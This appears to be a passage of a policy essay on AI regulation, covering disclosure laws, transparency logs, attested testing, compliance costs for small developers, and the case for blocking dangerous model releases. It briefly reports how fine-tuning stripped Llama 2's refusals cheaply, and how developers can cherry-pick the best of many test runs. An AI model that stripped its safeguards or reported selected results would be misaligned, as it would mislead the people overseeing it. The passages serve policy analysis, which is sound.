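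The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner, more staff and a stronger interest in algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). These changes may improve enforcement.

Much of the failure seems to come from the design of this particular law. If it had required employers to notify the city when they used such a tool, researchers would at least have known how many audits to expect. A light registry can therefore make a disclosure law work better. Illinois should have less trouble because its law covers a few large, well-known developers. But that law also sets no limit on how bad the results may be, and developers will have the same reason to reveal as little as possible.

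### How Certificate Transparency works

Web security had a similar trust problem, and public records solved much of it. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to that web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. A browser accepts a certificate from any authority on its list, so one careless authority can endanger every website, including those that have never dealt with it.

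In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar had passed its outside audits. It noticed the break-in within days but did not tell the public, who learned of it in late August after an Iranian Gmail user asked about a browser warning on a Google forum. Google could not have searched for the false certificate earlier, because there was no public list of what each authority had issued.

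Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that operators can add to but can't alter without detection. An authority submits each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to add it, usually within a day. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without these promises. Website owners can monitor the logs for certificates issued in their name that they didn't request.

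A log may hold billions of certificates, so it needs a way to prove that it contains a particular one without sending the whole list. It uses a hash tree. A hash is a fingerprint like the one in PlainLetter's record, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. With eight certificates, A to H, the tree works like this:

1. The log computes the hash of each certificate.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes: AB, CD, EF and GH.
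3. It repeats this to get ABCD and EFGH, and once more to get a single hash for the whole log, called the root. It signs and publishes the root.
4. To prove that C is in the log, it sends the hashes D, AB and EFGH.
5. The person checking hashes C, combines it with D to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH. If the result equals the published root, C is in the log.

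A proof for a log of eight certificates contains three hashes, because 2³ = 8. For a million certificates, it contains about 20, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is about 640 bytes long. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so the proof for a billion certificates contains about 30.

If the log's operator deleted or altered an old certificate, the root would no longer match. Anyone who had kept an earlier root could demand a similar short proof that the new log contains everything in the old one, and the operator couldn't produce it. A dishonest operator could still show different roots to different people, so somebody has to compare the roots.

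The logs soon led to sanctions. In September 2015 Google found that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google made Symantec log all its new certificates. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found more improper Symantec certificates in the logs. Google's Chrome browser stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in stages during 2018, after Symantec had sold its certificate business. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, another large authority, whose compliance failures had gone on for years.

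This was achieved without licensing websites. Anyone with a web address can get a free certificate in minutes, and the logs haven't made that harder. But the logs only provided evidence, which browser makers had to enforce. Chrome began requiring new certificates to be logged in April 2018, and Apple followed later that year. After that, an authority that refused to take part had almost no market for its certificates.

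Certificate authorities themselves are under something quite close to a licensing system, since each needs the approval of a few browser makers and can lose it. The precedent therefore gives open standards qualified support. Millions of websites could operate without permission because private gatekeepers, the browser makers, policed the much smaller number of authorities that vouch for them. App stores, cloud companies and large customers such as hospitals could be gatekeepers for AI, but they generally don't turn away models that are missing from a public log.

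### Signed model files and release logs

Developers can already sign their models. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, released the first stable version of a free tool that hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. A hospital that downloads PlainLetter can then check that its copy matches the one the company signed. The chipmaker Nvidia has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

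The tool can also enter the signature in a public log that uses a hash tree. A log of model releases could also include the hashes of each model's disclosure record and test results. Suppose the five-person company reports a 2.5% error rate on its hardest letters in March and quietly changes the figure to 1% in June. The hospital could use the log to prove that the company had published a different record in March. The same method would have exposed the New York employers who replaced their old audits, if somebody had kept copies.

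*Pramana* (2026) proposes signed records for individual decisions. A hiring tool would record each claim it makes about a candidate and the source of that claim. Auditors under Local Law 144 could then work from these records instead of reconstructing every candidate's score afterwards.

As with A2A's agent cards, a signature doesn't prove that the contents are true. A log also can't reveal a model that its developer never entered. Customers of closed models never receive the weights, so they can't compute the hash and need some other proof of which model is answering them.

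### Proving a test score

An outside evaluator usually tests a closed model by sending questions through the developer's service. The developer can then read the questions and could train its next model on them. The questions would stay secret if the evaluator ran the model on its own machines, but developers almost never share the weights needed to do this.

Attested hardware, which Apple uses to protect its users' requests, offers a way round this. In the summer of 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a sealed-off part of a Google server. Both sides approved the code beforehand, and the hardware confirmed that it was running that code. Google supplied the encrypted weights, and AVERI supplied encrypted questions from an unused reserve of a standard safety test. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with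 its own private questions.

The protection added less than 5% to the computing cost, according to figures that MINT Research cites from the joint technical report. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The method has advanced considerably since a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which used the old model GPT-2 and five rows of test data. But Flash-Lite is the smallest model in its family and ran on a single chip, while larger models need many.

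AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. It could not inspect all the code, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. The server also used Intel's protection technology, which is vulnerable to physical attacks such as TEE.fail, and Google, whose model AVERI was checking, had physical access to the server. The public learned even less, because AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and nobody published a score.

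Zero-knowledge proofs can remove the need to trust the hardware. Such a proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers used in it. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which works like a hash and prevents it from swapping them later. The developer then runs the test and produces a proof that a model with those weights gave these answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

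These proofs take much longer to produce than the answers. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes on one graphics processor to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, though the proof was under 200 kilobytes. At that rate, proofs for PlainLetter's 2,000 test letters would take about three weeks. In 2025 the company Polyhedra reported about 150 seconds for each token from an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core, or more than 12 hours for an answer of 300 tokens. More hardware would reduce the wait, but at these speeds proving a full set of tests on a much larger frontier model would be very expensive, and attested hardware is far cheaper for now.

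Neither method can show that the test was good. A fourth hospital would learn little about its own letters from a flawless proof of PlainLetter's 0.8% error rate, because the company tested the model only on letters from the original three. The proof also wouldn't show whether the test letters had been in the training data, unless it covered the training too.

A developer can also run many tests and prove only the best result. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on a public leaderboard, according to a 2025 paper that MINT Research cites. Suppose the five-person company tests 27 equally good versions of PlainLetter, each on a different set of 2,000 letters and each with a true error rate of 0.8%. A typical version would make 16 mistakes, but by luck the best of the 27 would probably make only about eight. The company could then truthfully prove an error rate of 0.4%.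 Requiring developers to enter every test in a public log before running it would make this harder, but an auditor would still have to look for tests they had left out.

### Content credentials on social media

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for signed records of where images, videos and sound recordings come from. The standard is a useful test of voluntary adoption because large technology companies helped write it and had promised to label AI-generated content.

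A camera or AI tool that follows the standard attaches a manifest to each file. The manifest lists facts such as which tool made the picture, what edits followed and whether AI was involved. It also contains a hash of the picture, and the tool signs the entire manifest. A viewer's software checks the signature and hashes the picture again, so it can detect any change made after signing. However, anyone can remove the manifest by taking a screenshot, and the copy then looks like a picture that never had one.

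Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an audit published in March 2026, tested five platforms that had promised to label AI-generated content. A journalist made more than 200 images and videos with AI tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. An earlier Indicator audit of 516 posts had also found repeated failures on five large platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved by the March audit.

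Part of the problem is that companies record the same fact in different metadata fields. Meta, which owns Instagram, sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet its own AI tool did not seem to attach the coalition's manifests and instead marked its pictures with an older kind of metadata. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by the news industry's standards body IPTC, reports that Instagram recognised some of these pictures as AI-generated but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. According to the marketing company Makeinfluence, most large platforms also strip manifests from uploaded files, so people who download a picture can't check it themselves.

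Manifests are still rare. By July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* had found them in only 15 of the 6,845 images in its sample, or 0.22%. Company support is growing faster, and C2PA says TikTok joined its steering committee the same month.

Certificate Transparency succeeded because browsers could refuse a certificate that was missing from the logs. Social media platforms can't refuse every picture without a manifest, since nearly all genuine photographs lack one too. Platforms also gain little from labelling, because labels may put people off posts that would otherwise keep them on the site. Indicator found that rules on AI labels had been approved or were about to take effect in California, the European Union, India, South Korea and Vietnam. These rules could make the large platforms more consistent, but they will do less about people who set out to deceive, since they can choose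 a tool that attaches no manifest.

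## Costs for small developers and effects on innovation

Licence applications, registry entries and data summaries all take time, and a cost that Google would hardly notice can close a small company. If complying with a rule cost any company $200,000, for example, that would be 20% of revenue for one earning $1 million a year and 0.02% for one earning $1 billion.

The more a model would earn, the more a delay costs its developer. Suppose a new model earns most of its money in its first 180 days, before rivals catch up. An 18-day wait, the length of the Fable 5 suspension, uses up a tenth of that period. If the model would have earned $500 million over the 180 days at a steady rate, the wait costs $50 million. The wait would therefore cost a large developer far more than the $200,000.

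Dean Ball argued in his essay *What Should Be Done* that a laboratory recoups a large part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors appear and margins shrink. He gave no figures, and he disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which gains from faster releases. He also assumes that this profitable period ends on a fixed date. If every developer had to wait 18 days, rival models would arrive 18 days later too, and much of the loss from waiting would disappear. But rivals with open-weight models would not have to wait, because the American framework exempts those models for now.

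Waiting for approval is hard on a small developer because it has to pay its staff before it has sold anything. If a five-person company spends $50,000 a month, a ten-month review costs it $500,000 before its first hospital customer pays.

### What permission costs makers of medical devices

Medical devices provide some of the best evidence on the burden of requiring permission. The FDA sorts devices into three classes, with requirements that range from a strict licence to something like a light registry. To sell a high-risk Class III device, a company generally needs an approval based on clinical evidence. For Class II, it usually has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For Class I, it generally only has to register its facility.

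Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies that put the average cost of the Class III process at $75 million. The Class II process cost $24 million and delayed sales by ten months.

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first company to bring a new kind of device to the FDA spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the next one. By a rough calculation, this delay cost at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

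Stern found that review times fell when the FDA published clear guidance on what it wanted to see. They had little to do with how novel the technology was, even though one might expect regulators to need more time to understand something new. In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, an early version of the paper covering approvals from 1977 to 2007, review times for later applicants fell by about 40%. Small companies were also less likely to be first in a new category. This may be because they can't afford the longer wait for first applicants, though they may have had other reasons to stay away.

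Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device to a lower class. The FDA moved 12 types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and several dozen more from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared each with similar types whose class did not change.

After a move from Class III to Class II, patent filings and new devices rose by 140% to about 340%, depending on the comparison. The number of companies submitting a device for the first time rose by 600%, though from a very low base of one company every ten years for each device type. Companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions by roughly 850%, and those with the most by about 50%. Experience of the process had apparently protected established companies from competition.

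Moving devices from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on patents, and these were not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. Prices of the medical procedures that use these devices fell by 32% when a language model matched devices to procedures, but by only about 13% when human coders did the matching.

Surprisingly, hospitalisations linked to a device fell by 61% to 71% after it moved to Class I. Rogers attributes this mainly to lawsuits. A company with a Class II device could often defend itself in court by pointing to its FDA clearance, but lost that defence when the device moved to Class I. The improvement was concentrated among large companies. Small companies have less to fear from a lawsuit because they can go bankrupt instead of paying damages, so Rogers suggests making them buy liability insurance. When the FDA moved another group of devices in 2015, their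 makers had already lost the defence, and safety did not change.

If Rogers is right, states such as Texas may be wrong to protect companies that follow a recognised AI framework from liability. The threat of a lawsuit seems to have kept the device makers careful once the FDA stopped reviewing their products.

The evidence on safety is weaker for the moves from Class III to Class II. Rogers found no consistent change, but the preferred comparison suggests hospitalisations may have risen. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler described the results in an earlier version as mixed and somewhat noisy. The FDA also chose device types it already considered relatively safe, so the results don't show what would happen if it chose devices at random and stopped reviewing them.

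Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II makes it more dangerous only if the type has been in use for less than about 30 years. For a move to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. By then, engineers know how the devices fail and have written standards to prevent those failures.

Evidence from Europe is thinner. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review from November 2026, says that until recently the claim that slow EU assessments reduce innovation rested on what companies said about themselves. The review now also cites an economic model. A patent runs from the day of filing, so a longer assessment leaves less time to sell the device under protection. In the model, adding three years of protection for the riskiest devices raises development effort by about 13%, but the size of the effect depends on how the model is set up.

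### What privacy duties cost without a licence

The GDPR is a useful comparison because it imposes many duties without a general licensing requirement. A developer can normally launch an app in Europe without first asking a privacy regulator. The GDPR should therefore have done small companies little harm if the need for permission is their main burden.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. The number of apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the law also kept out apps that people wanted.

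A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes that the law caused the drop in apps. Google was clearing outdated apps out of its store at about the same time, and more than 116,000 disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, about two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which removes old apps continually, had no comparable drop. Janßen and her co-authors had considered Google's policy changes but thought the timing ruled them out. They also admitted that they lacked a good comparison group, because the law covers any app with users in the EU, wherever its developer is based.

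The Oxford objection seems strong enough to set aside the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps. It is less damaging to the same paper's survey of 650 German app developers, which Janßen and colleagues conducted in 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it. These figures rely on the developers' own accounts, but they may understate the effect because the survey reached only developers still in business.

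Investors also became more cautious. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, which compared venture deals in the EU and the United States up to April 2019. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States, and by 30% for companies up to three years old. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. The fall was larger in the first six months than in the next six, so part of it may have been temporary.

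*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, suggests that much of the change came from American investors. EU deals that they led fell by about 21%. Deals by European investors fell by 13%, but this was not statistically significant. American investors also joined more deals led by European investors, presumably because the European partner understood the law better.

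Small websites lost a larger share of their visits than large ones after the GDPR took effect. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024) covers 6,387 popular websites and estimates that the law cut weekly visits by about 10% after 18 months. The smallest tenth lost 21% and the largest tenth 9%. Nearly a quarter of the sites gained visits, so some of the traffic probably moved between sites.

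The law also helped the biggest suppliers, at least for a while. *Privacy and Market Concentration* studied the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites use for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors. Websites tended to keep the best-known suppliers, above all Facebook and Google, and market concentration rose by 17%. Both effects had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

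The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seems to have had a modest average cost for companies. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. Two years after the law took effect, EU companies stored 26% less data than similar American ones. They estimate that the law made data 22% more expensive but raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because most companies spend little on data. Data costs rose less for larger companies. The study leaves out multinationals and any effect on innovation.

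These findings count against a simple case for open standards. The GDPR burdened small companies more than large ones, even though it did not make anyone wait for a licence. Without a licence requirement, a five-person company would avoid the wait but would still have to complete the compliance paperwork.

A supporter of open standards could reply that the GDPR is a poor example because it is so vague. It tells companies to take "appropriate" measures, given the state of the art and the cost. As Jia and colleagues point out, many start-ups rely on big platforms to work out what the law requires, and many of the platforms did not announce their plans until around the deadline. A precise specification, free to download, would have saved the start-ups some of this trouble. But in the German survey, only 36% of developers complained that they didn't know the details of the law, while 85% complained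 of administrative burdens. A clearer rule could help developers understand the law but still leave most of the administrative burden.

These studies also measure the law's costs much better than its benefits. Apps became less intrusive after it took effect, though the trend had started earlier. Some costs are also justified, such as the income a company loses when a rule stops it from selling its users' medical histories.

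### Estimates for the AI Act

Estimates of the AI Act's cost differ mainly because they are based on different kinds of company. A 2021 study for the Commission put the cost of compliance at 17% of investment in AI, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. The Center for Data Innovation, which opposes much of the Act, then used the study to argue that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

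CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that had co-written the official study, replied that this figure was too high. The dispute is about the cost of the quality management system, the set of procedures that EN 18286 now covers. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the Commission's staff left this cost out of their assessment because they thought most AI companies already had such a system.

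Later estimates differ just as widely. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece against the Act in The Parliament Magazine, gives figures for a company of 50 people. At the other end, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, covers developers of general-purpose models.

| Estimate by | For whom | Cost | Main assumption |
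|---|---|---|---|
| CEPS | A provider of a high-risk system | €193,000–330,000 to set up, then €71,400 a year | The company has no quality management system yet |
| The Parliament Magazine | A 50-person company whose AI tool counts as high-risk | €320,000–600,000 at first, then up to €150,000 a year | The tool belongs in a regulated industry |
| The Future Society | A developer of a general-purpose model | 0.07–1.34% of the cost of building the model | Five people work on compliance for three months, at San Francisco salaries |

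The top of CEPS's range plus one year's maintenance comes to about €401,000, so the two sides nearly agree on the price but disagree about how many small companies would have to pay all of it. A firm that already makes medical devices will have most of the procedures in place, but PlainLetter, with five people, probably has none. If it counted as high-risk, the set-up alone would cost between €39,000 and €66,000 per person.

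The Future Society based its estimate on an early draft of the rules and describes its assumptions as conservative. The estimate includes the cost of a second outside evaluation, on the assumption that the model fails the first. For a developer that spends $100 million on a model, the highest figure would be $1.34 million. But the same work, five people for three months, would occupy the entire staff of the company with the hospital letters for a quarter of its working year.

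*The AI Act* (2022), a review of the official figures by the consultancy Intellera, points out that the Commission calculated compliance costs as a fixed share of the whole AI market. That method makes costs proportional to sales, so it can't detect a burden that falls mainly on small firms. Intellera instead modelled a company with 150 employees and revenue of €23.2 million, which spends about €3.4 million a year on AI development. CEPS's upper figure of €401,000 would be 1.7% of that company's revenue, but nearly 12% of its AI budget.

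Companies that need an outside assessment also have to pay the assessor. BSI, which writes standards and certifies products, allows at least three days to assess a system's technical documentation, datasets and models. The time depends partly on how complete and well written the documentation is, so good records in a standard form could save a small developer some money even when its system needs approval.

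In late 2022 the appliedAI Institute and several European AI associations surveyed 113 start-ups about a draft of the EU's AI Act. About a third expected their systems to count as high-risk, whereas the European Commission had assumed 5% to 15%. About 16% said they were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. Companies often threaten to leave before a law passes, so the survey is better evidence of confusion about the risk categories than of what start-ups would do.

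### Exemptions by size

Lawmakers can reduce costs for small developers by exempting them or giving them lighter duties. SB 53's main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom a cost of $200,000 is at most 0.04% of revenue. California's training-data law has no such threshold, but it requires much less.

The AI Act mostly reduces small companies' duties rather than removing them. As passed in 2024, it lets these companies file simplified technical documentation and requires assessors to charge them lower fees. Companies with fewer than ten employees can also comply with parts of the quality management rules in a simplified way.

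For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the Act caps a large company's fine at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a small company's at whichever is lower. If the five-person company had a turnover of €1 million, its fine could be no more than €30,000.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues from the GDPR studies that uniform duties burden small companies more than large ones, and that the heaviest duties should apply only to the largest users of data. India's data protection law has a similar tier of heavier duties, but the government decides who belongs in it and could use that power for other purposes.

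An exemption for small developers may not help those that handle sensitive data. The GDPR, as adopted, excuses companies with fewer than 250 employees from keeping some records, but not if they process health data. A hospital could also demand the same documents in its contract, even if the law doesn't require them.

Exempting one developer from documentation can raise costs for another. If the AI Act's exemption for open models spares the developer of OpenBase most of the documentation, the company that builds PlainLetter on top of it may have to work out the missing facts itself. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports that companies with high-risk systems have had trouble getting compliance information about open-source models.

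### When approval helps a company sell

Approval can also help a company find customers. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses that the FDA has not reviewed, so researchers can see what happens when the agency later approves one of those uses. According to *Regulatory Approval and Expanded Market Size*, such an approval raised the share of patients with that condition who took the drug by 4.1 percentage points, from roughly 10% to 14%. The drug was the same before and after, so the increase must have come from the approval and its effects, such as more advertising or insurers being more willing to pay.

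Small companies can also gain from a regulator's help. Since 2012 the FDA has offered closer guidance to companies with promising drugs for serious diseases. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026) found that this programme shortened clinical development by 23% without making the drugs less safe. The programme made the most difference to less experienced companies, which probably had the most to learn about what the agency wanted.

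A hospital might well buy PlainLetter from a five-person company it knows nothing about if a body it trusts has approved the product. Ball expects that few large corporations would buy from a laboratory that private auditors hadn't certified, and that such a laboratory would struggle to get insurance. Certification would reward companies that pass, but if nobody buys from a company without a certificate, a small developer that can't afford one is no better off than under a licence.

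### Which findings carry over to AI models

The effect of company size should carry over to AI because it depends on fixed costs, which aren't specific to any technology. The opening arithmetic overstates the effect a little, since a large developer has more models to document and more questions to answer. But a company with one product can't spread the cost of a legal team over many models, as Google can.

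Clear criteria would probably help AI developers too. Device makers and drug companies moved faster when the FDA told them what it wanted, and uncertainty seems to explain part of what the GDPR cost start-ups. This is a strong argument against the secret American framework, whose details a start-up outside the White House preview can't look up, but a much weaker one against licensing under published rules. A small developer might prefer a licence with a clear test and a two-week deadline to a disclosure duty that only a lawyer can interpret.

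The effects are unlikely to be the same size for AI models. Device reviews take months or years, while the American waits of 2026 lasted weeks. But a device may sell for many years, so a ten-month delay uses up about 8% of a ten-year sales life, slightly less than the 10% that an 18-day wait takes from a frontier model that sells for 180 days. This comparison applies only to frontier models. PlainLetter could sell to hospitals for years, so a short wait would matter less to it than the cost of the tests.

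The GDPR figures come largely from apps and websites that depend on advertising. Start-ups selling to consumers lost more investment than those selling to businesses, so a company that sells to hospitals might do better than average. AI model developers also depend far more on data than the typical company in Demirer's study, where data was a small share of costs.

Rogers's safety findings are the hardest to apply to frontier models. They concern devices with decades of accident reports, while large language models have been on the market for only a few years. They might support lighter rules for an old and narrow use of AI, such as software that reads handwritten addresses. The findings also depend on the threat of lawsuits, which deterred companies that could afford to pay damages. A faulty device usually injures one patient at a time, but a frontier model that helped to shut down a power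 grid could cause more damage than its developer is worth. Even a very large company would then have as little to lose from one more lawsuit as the small device makers did.

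## Dangerous capabilities and the case for a power to block releases

If a model could do more damage than its developer is worth, the threat of a lawsuit may not keep the developer careful. Many people who doubt that open standards are enough therefore want a public authority to be able to stop some releases in advance. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some models can help people cause very severe harm.
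2. Disclosure warns others about a dangerous model but does not stop the developer from releasing it.
3. Nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them.
4. Somebody must therefore be able to refuse before the release.

This argument covers only open-weight models, because a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The case for blocking a closed model has to rest on harm that happens before anyone notices it, or on the risk that someone steals the weights.

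### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic backed the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since concluded that such laws are not enough. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a strict law would probably have created a lot of useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure was supposed to produce the evidence for a better law.

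Amodei thinks evidence now exists, at least for hacking. According to Anthropic's summary of its proposals, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei thinks biological risks may follow soon.

He wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified outsider would test each powerful model, and the government could block or reverse its release. It could use this power only to address the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

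Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei complains that medicines typically take seven to eight years to get through regulators in the United States and Europe, and fears that AI-designed drugs will overload the system. He can consistently want faster approval for drugs and stricter checks on models if he thinks models are more dangerous. But drug approval also shows how slow such a system can become.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to publish a safety framework, test results for each markedly more capable model and, every six months, a report on their overall risks. An independent evaluator would see the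 unredacted reports, examine the models and publish its own review.

Anthropic offers several options for the blocking power. In the most cautious version, an agency could act only in specific cases, such as a missing report, an evaluator with too little access, or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency couldn't act on its own opinion of the risk, and it would have to ask a court to impose the penalty. This would make political abuse harder, but the agency could do very little about a danger the evaluator missed.

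Most of the remedies would also come after a release. The agency could stop developers from deploying further models until they fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Developers would not need approval before an ordinary release, whereas an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it.

Critics say Anthropic's position serves its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. The framework's thresholds exempt small companies, which counts against the simplest version of this charge. Anthropic would also have to obey the rules, but it already does much of what it proposes, so complying would cost it less than it would cost rivals that don't. It also sells closed models, which a regulator can allow more safely than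 open ones. These advantages are reasons to check Anthropic's evidence carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

### Defenders, rivals and approved users

Few people now deny that a model that finds thousands of serious software flaws can help criminals, but the owners of the software need the same ability to find and repair those flaws. If the makers of browsers and operating systems get the model early, almost everyone benefits, because one repair reaches all their users. A hospital that wrote its own booking system gains much less, and may get access to the model on the same day as the people who want to attack it.

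This objection is weaker for biological weapons. Early access would help defenders less because a new vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software patch, which a company can release within days.

Dean Ball also doubts that developers can learn to make models safe without releasing them. In his essay *What Should Be Done*, he points out that Anthropic released Fable with very strict safeguards. He thinks large-scale use would have shown the company where it could relax them safely. This argument is good for harms that appear gradually and that a developer can correct, but much weaker for a harm that kills thousands of people the first time it happens.

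A block may also achieve little if other developers soon catch up. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is still similar, blocking one American model would delay the spread of its capabilities by a few months at most, unless the government could also slow other developers. That might be enough time to repair the most important software, but it would do little to prevent the spread of a biological capability.

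Developers also reach the same capability with less computing power each year, so thresholds go out of date. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. It would then be far below the threshold in California's law and about to drop below Anthropic's.

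Some capable models already fell below both thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of Anthropic's threshold. V3 was close to the best American models of its day on many tests. Anthropic suggests that governments may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do.

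Ball's most serious objection is that if only a narrow group can use the best models, it will probably consist of organisations that are already rich or powerful, including the federal government. The public would struggle to see what they did with the models.

This objection applies more to some blocking powers than to others. A regulator that keeps a model from everyone gives no customer an advantage, but the American officials who cleared lists of trusted partners in 2026 also chose who could use a model first. A law could allow the government to delay a release but forbid it from choosing the customers, although defenders would then lose their head start. Anthropic's framework would partly address the objection by requiring the agency to treat equally capable models alike and letting developers challenge its decisions in court.

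### Why open-weight releases are different

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people copy them to other websites, compress them to run on smaller machines and build new models from them. Deleting the original file does not affect these copies. Even when a developer limits a release, the weights can spread beyond the approved recipients. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later somebody posted them publicly, and Meta's requests to take the copies down did not remove them all.

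Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Meta had trained Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues trained it further until it refused only about 1% of them. This cost less than $200 and used a single graphics processor.

One way developers can reduce the danger before they publish a model is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to recover. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this with text about biological threats. Further training on 300 million tokens about the subject restored little of the missing knowledge. But the models could use such information if someone supplied it in a question, so the method works less well against attackers who can find the right documents.

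A developer can also try to make its own model dangerous before releasing it. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking and to stop refusing requests. It concluded that even this version did not reach the level that its safety framework treats as highly dangerous. This is the right kind of test for an open-weight model, because users will try the same thing. But OpenAI ran the test on its own product and decided what counted as a pass.

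A developer can also run the model as a closed service for a few months, watch for misuse and then publish the weights. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months in 2019. A delay can't prevent misuse for ever, but it lets the developer cancel the release if a serious problem appears.

Blocking open-weight models also has drawbacks. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' letters to another company. PlainLetter's developers could not have built their product without OpenBase, and researchers can study open weights in ways that closed services rarely allow.

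Supporters of open models want governments to look at marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and search engines. In July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department reached a similar view and advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them.

Marginal risk is a sensible test for one release, but it can mislead over a series. Ten releases that each raise the danger by 10% may all look acceptable individually, but together they multiply it by about 2.6. A regulator would have to compare new models with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest competitor.

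The four-step argument implies that open-weight models need the most scrutiny before release. The American framework of 2026 instead exempts them for now. The exemption might be reasonable while open models are less capable, but it would need to end before one became dangerous.

### What export controls can reach

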